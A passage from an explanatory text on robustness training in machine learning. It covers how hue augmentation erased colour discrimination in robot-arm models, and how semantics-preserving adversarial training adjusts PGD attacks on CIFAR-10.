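On greyscale pictures, the original model's success rate fell to 10.0%, but the retrained model scored 90.5%, about the same as with colour. The retrained model had learned to do without colour almost entirely. This did not show up in the ordinary scores because the simulated tasks rarely required telling apart objects that differed only in colour.

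Watanabe and colleagues then instructed a real robot arm to pick up either a red ball or an otherwise identical blue one. They also tried a version of the training that varied the other properties but not hue. The table gives success rates for SmolVLA and a second model, π0.5, in per cent over 80 trials, with a margin of error of roughly ten points.

| Training | SmolVLA, normal light | SmolVLA, spotlight | π0.5, normal light | π0.5, spotlight |
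|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 78.8 | 21.3 | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| Random changes, including hue | 48.8 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 47.5 |
| Random changes, hue fixed | 95.0 | 88.8 | 51.3 | 55.0 |

After training with random hues, SmolVLA succeeded in 39 of the 80 trials in normal light and grasped the wrong ball in 37. It could still find and lift a ball, but it chose the right colour no more often than chance. Leaving hue out of the random changes solved the problem for SmolVLA, even though some of the spotlights were coloured.

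The same training made less difference to π0.5 in normal light. That model often chose the wrong colour even without any random changes. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its earlier training is the cause. Avoiding hue changes can only preserve an ability to distinguish colours that the model already has.

Whether a hue shift preserves meaning depends on the task. A red car recoloured green is still a car, but a red ball recoloured green no longer matches the description "the red ball". A developer who adds recoloured pictures to the training data is deciding that colour will not matter in any later use of the model.

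Adversarial training with pixel attacks can cause a similar problem even when no one chooses a property for the model to ignore. In an extreme case, the certified MNIST model that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues examined usually gave the same answer after a digit was altered so that people read it as a different one.

Lee, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, suggest that the attacks used in training may partly cause the sensitivity. They examined CIFAR-10 pictures attacked using an adversarially trained network. At a budget of 32/255, the objects changed completely, with a ship turning into an aeroplane. At 16/255, many pictures were ambiguous. At the usual 8/255, the objects were still recognisable, but some pictures showed traces of another class. Training on such pictures with their original labels teaches the network to ignore features that people use.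 Lee and colleagues relied on their own inspection of examples, so they could not say how common such pictures are.

Lee and colleagues' remedy changes the attack used in training. That attack, PGD, normally lowers the model's confidence in the correct label by any available means, including making a ship look more like an aeroplane. They give the correct label a weight of 1 − α in the loss and divide the remaining α equally among the other labels. With ten classes and α = 0.2, the correct label has a weight of 0.8 and each of the others about 0.02. This reduces how much the attack can raise the loss by pushing a picture towards one particular wrong class.

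On CIFAR-10, adding this to the TRADES method improved robust accuracy under both PGD and another strong attack, but lowered clean accuracy. Adding it to MART, a different method, improved robust accuracy under PGD but lowered it under the other attack. A larger α also weakens the training attack, so the network is trained less on damaging changes.

Higher robust accuracy cannot show that training or preprocessing has removed the sensitivity. The measure assumes that the correct label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, so it counts a network's original answer as correct even when a perturbation has changed the image's meaning.
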